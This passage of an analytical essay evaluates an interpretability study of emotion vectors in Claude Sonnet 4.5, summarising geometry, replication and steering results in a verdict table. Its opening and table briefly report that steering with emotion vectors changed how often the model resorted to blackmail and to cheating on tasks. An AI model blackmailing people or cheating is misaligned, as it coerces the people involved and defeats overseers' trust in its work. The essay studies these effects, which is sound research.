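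However, the two axes and ten clusters don't closely predict the effects of individual vectors. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so valence can't explain those effects. "Sad" and "desperate" had opposite effects even though they are in the same cluster. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common. Adding "angry" also did, but only up to a point, after which the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage.

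*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* offers a more modest explanation of such effects, based on smaller models. Moving along the valence and arousal axes changes the probabilities of particular words, and those words then change the behaviour. In Claude, adding the "desperate" vector sometimes led to cheating with no visible emotion in the model's reasoning. If the explanation applies to Claude, the words that changed its behaviour in those cases would have to be ones that don't look emotional.

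### Relations between emotions, and errors

These experiments all change one emotion at a time. They show causal sensitivity to the vectors, and the preference results suggest that later processing responds to how the emotions are ordered by valence. None of them directly tests whether the model uses a relation *between* emotions. To test this, a researcher could subtract the vector for "annoyed" from the vector for "furious" and add the result to an activation for "nervous". If the model uses a general relation of intensity, its output should move towards "terrified".

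The study comes closest in its work on dialogue, where Claude has separate sets of vectors for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. The other speaker's "angry" vector was most similar to the present speaker's "sorry" and "guilty", and adding it to a simple greeting made the model apologise. This looks like a relation between one person's emotion and another's response. But the evidence is mainly a table of single replies, some incoherent, and the researchers warn that the artificial dialogues may have created some of the similarities.

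Williams's other question, about success relevance, also remains open. Sofroniew and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model needs emotion concepts to predict what people in a text will say and do, but they didn't test whether Claude predicts people better when its geometry is closer to the human one. The blackmail and cheating results don't test this either, because neither task has a correct answer that depends on getting an emotion right.

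For the same reason, those experiments can't show that a vector ever *mis*represents an emotion. The study does include some hard cases, such as someone saying that they are *not* feeling an emotion. The emotion's vector is then active at the emotion word in early layers but drops almost to zero in later ones. To test real errors, researchers would need stories in which Claude misreads a character, perhaps by taking sarcasm for delight, and would check whether the "delighted" vector is active when it does.

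### The verdict

| Test | Result | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out emotions in new text | Vectors respond to fitting passages and messages, but without hit or miss rates | They carry information about emotions, with unknown reliability |
| Nuisance attributes | "Afraid" follows a dangerous dose when the wording barely changes; bodily symptoms unchecked | The content goes beyond vocabulary in at least some cases |
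| Word associations | Static vectors identify 41% to 51% of 12 emotions in similar stories | Recognising emotions in the stories is weak evidence |
| Geometry | 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal on 45 words; dominance untested | A coarse match, more secure for valence |
| Replication in Gemma | Valence holds up; arousal depends on the layer and the set of emotions | The valence match is not peculiar to Claude |
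| Adding vectors | Large changes in preferences, blackmail and cheating | The model can use individual vectors |
| Relations between emotions | No direct test | Use of the wider structure is unproven |
| The model's own errors | No test | No evidence yet of misrepresentation |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has vectors that partially match human emotion concepts. The match is good for valence, the order from unpleasant to pleasant, with a correlation of 0.81 on 45 words. It is moderate for arousal, at 0.66, though arousal may not be a stable axis. Families of emotions match loosely, but this match has not been scored. Whether dominance or most of the remaining variation among the vectors matches is unknown. Individual vectors affect later processing, so they are good candidates for representations of emotion concepts. Only the valence order may be an exploited correspondence, and only for the model's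 stated preferences. Even this is uncertain, because nobody has yet shown that matching the human order helps the model succeed at anything.
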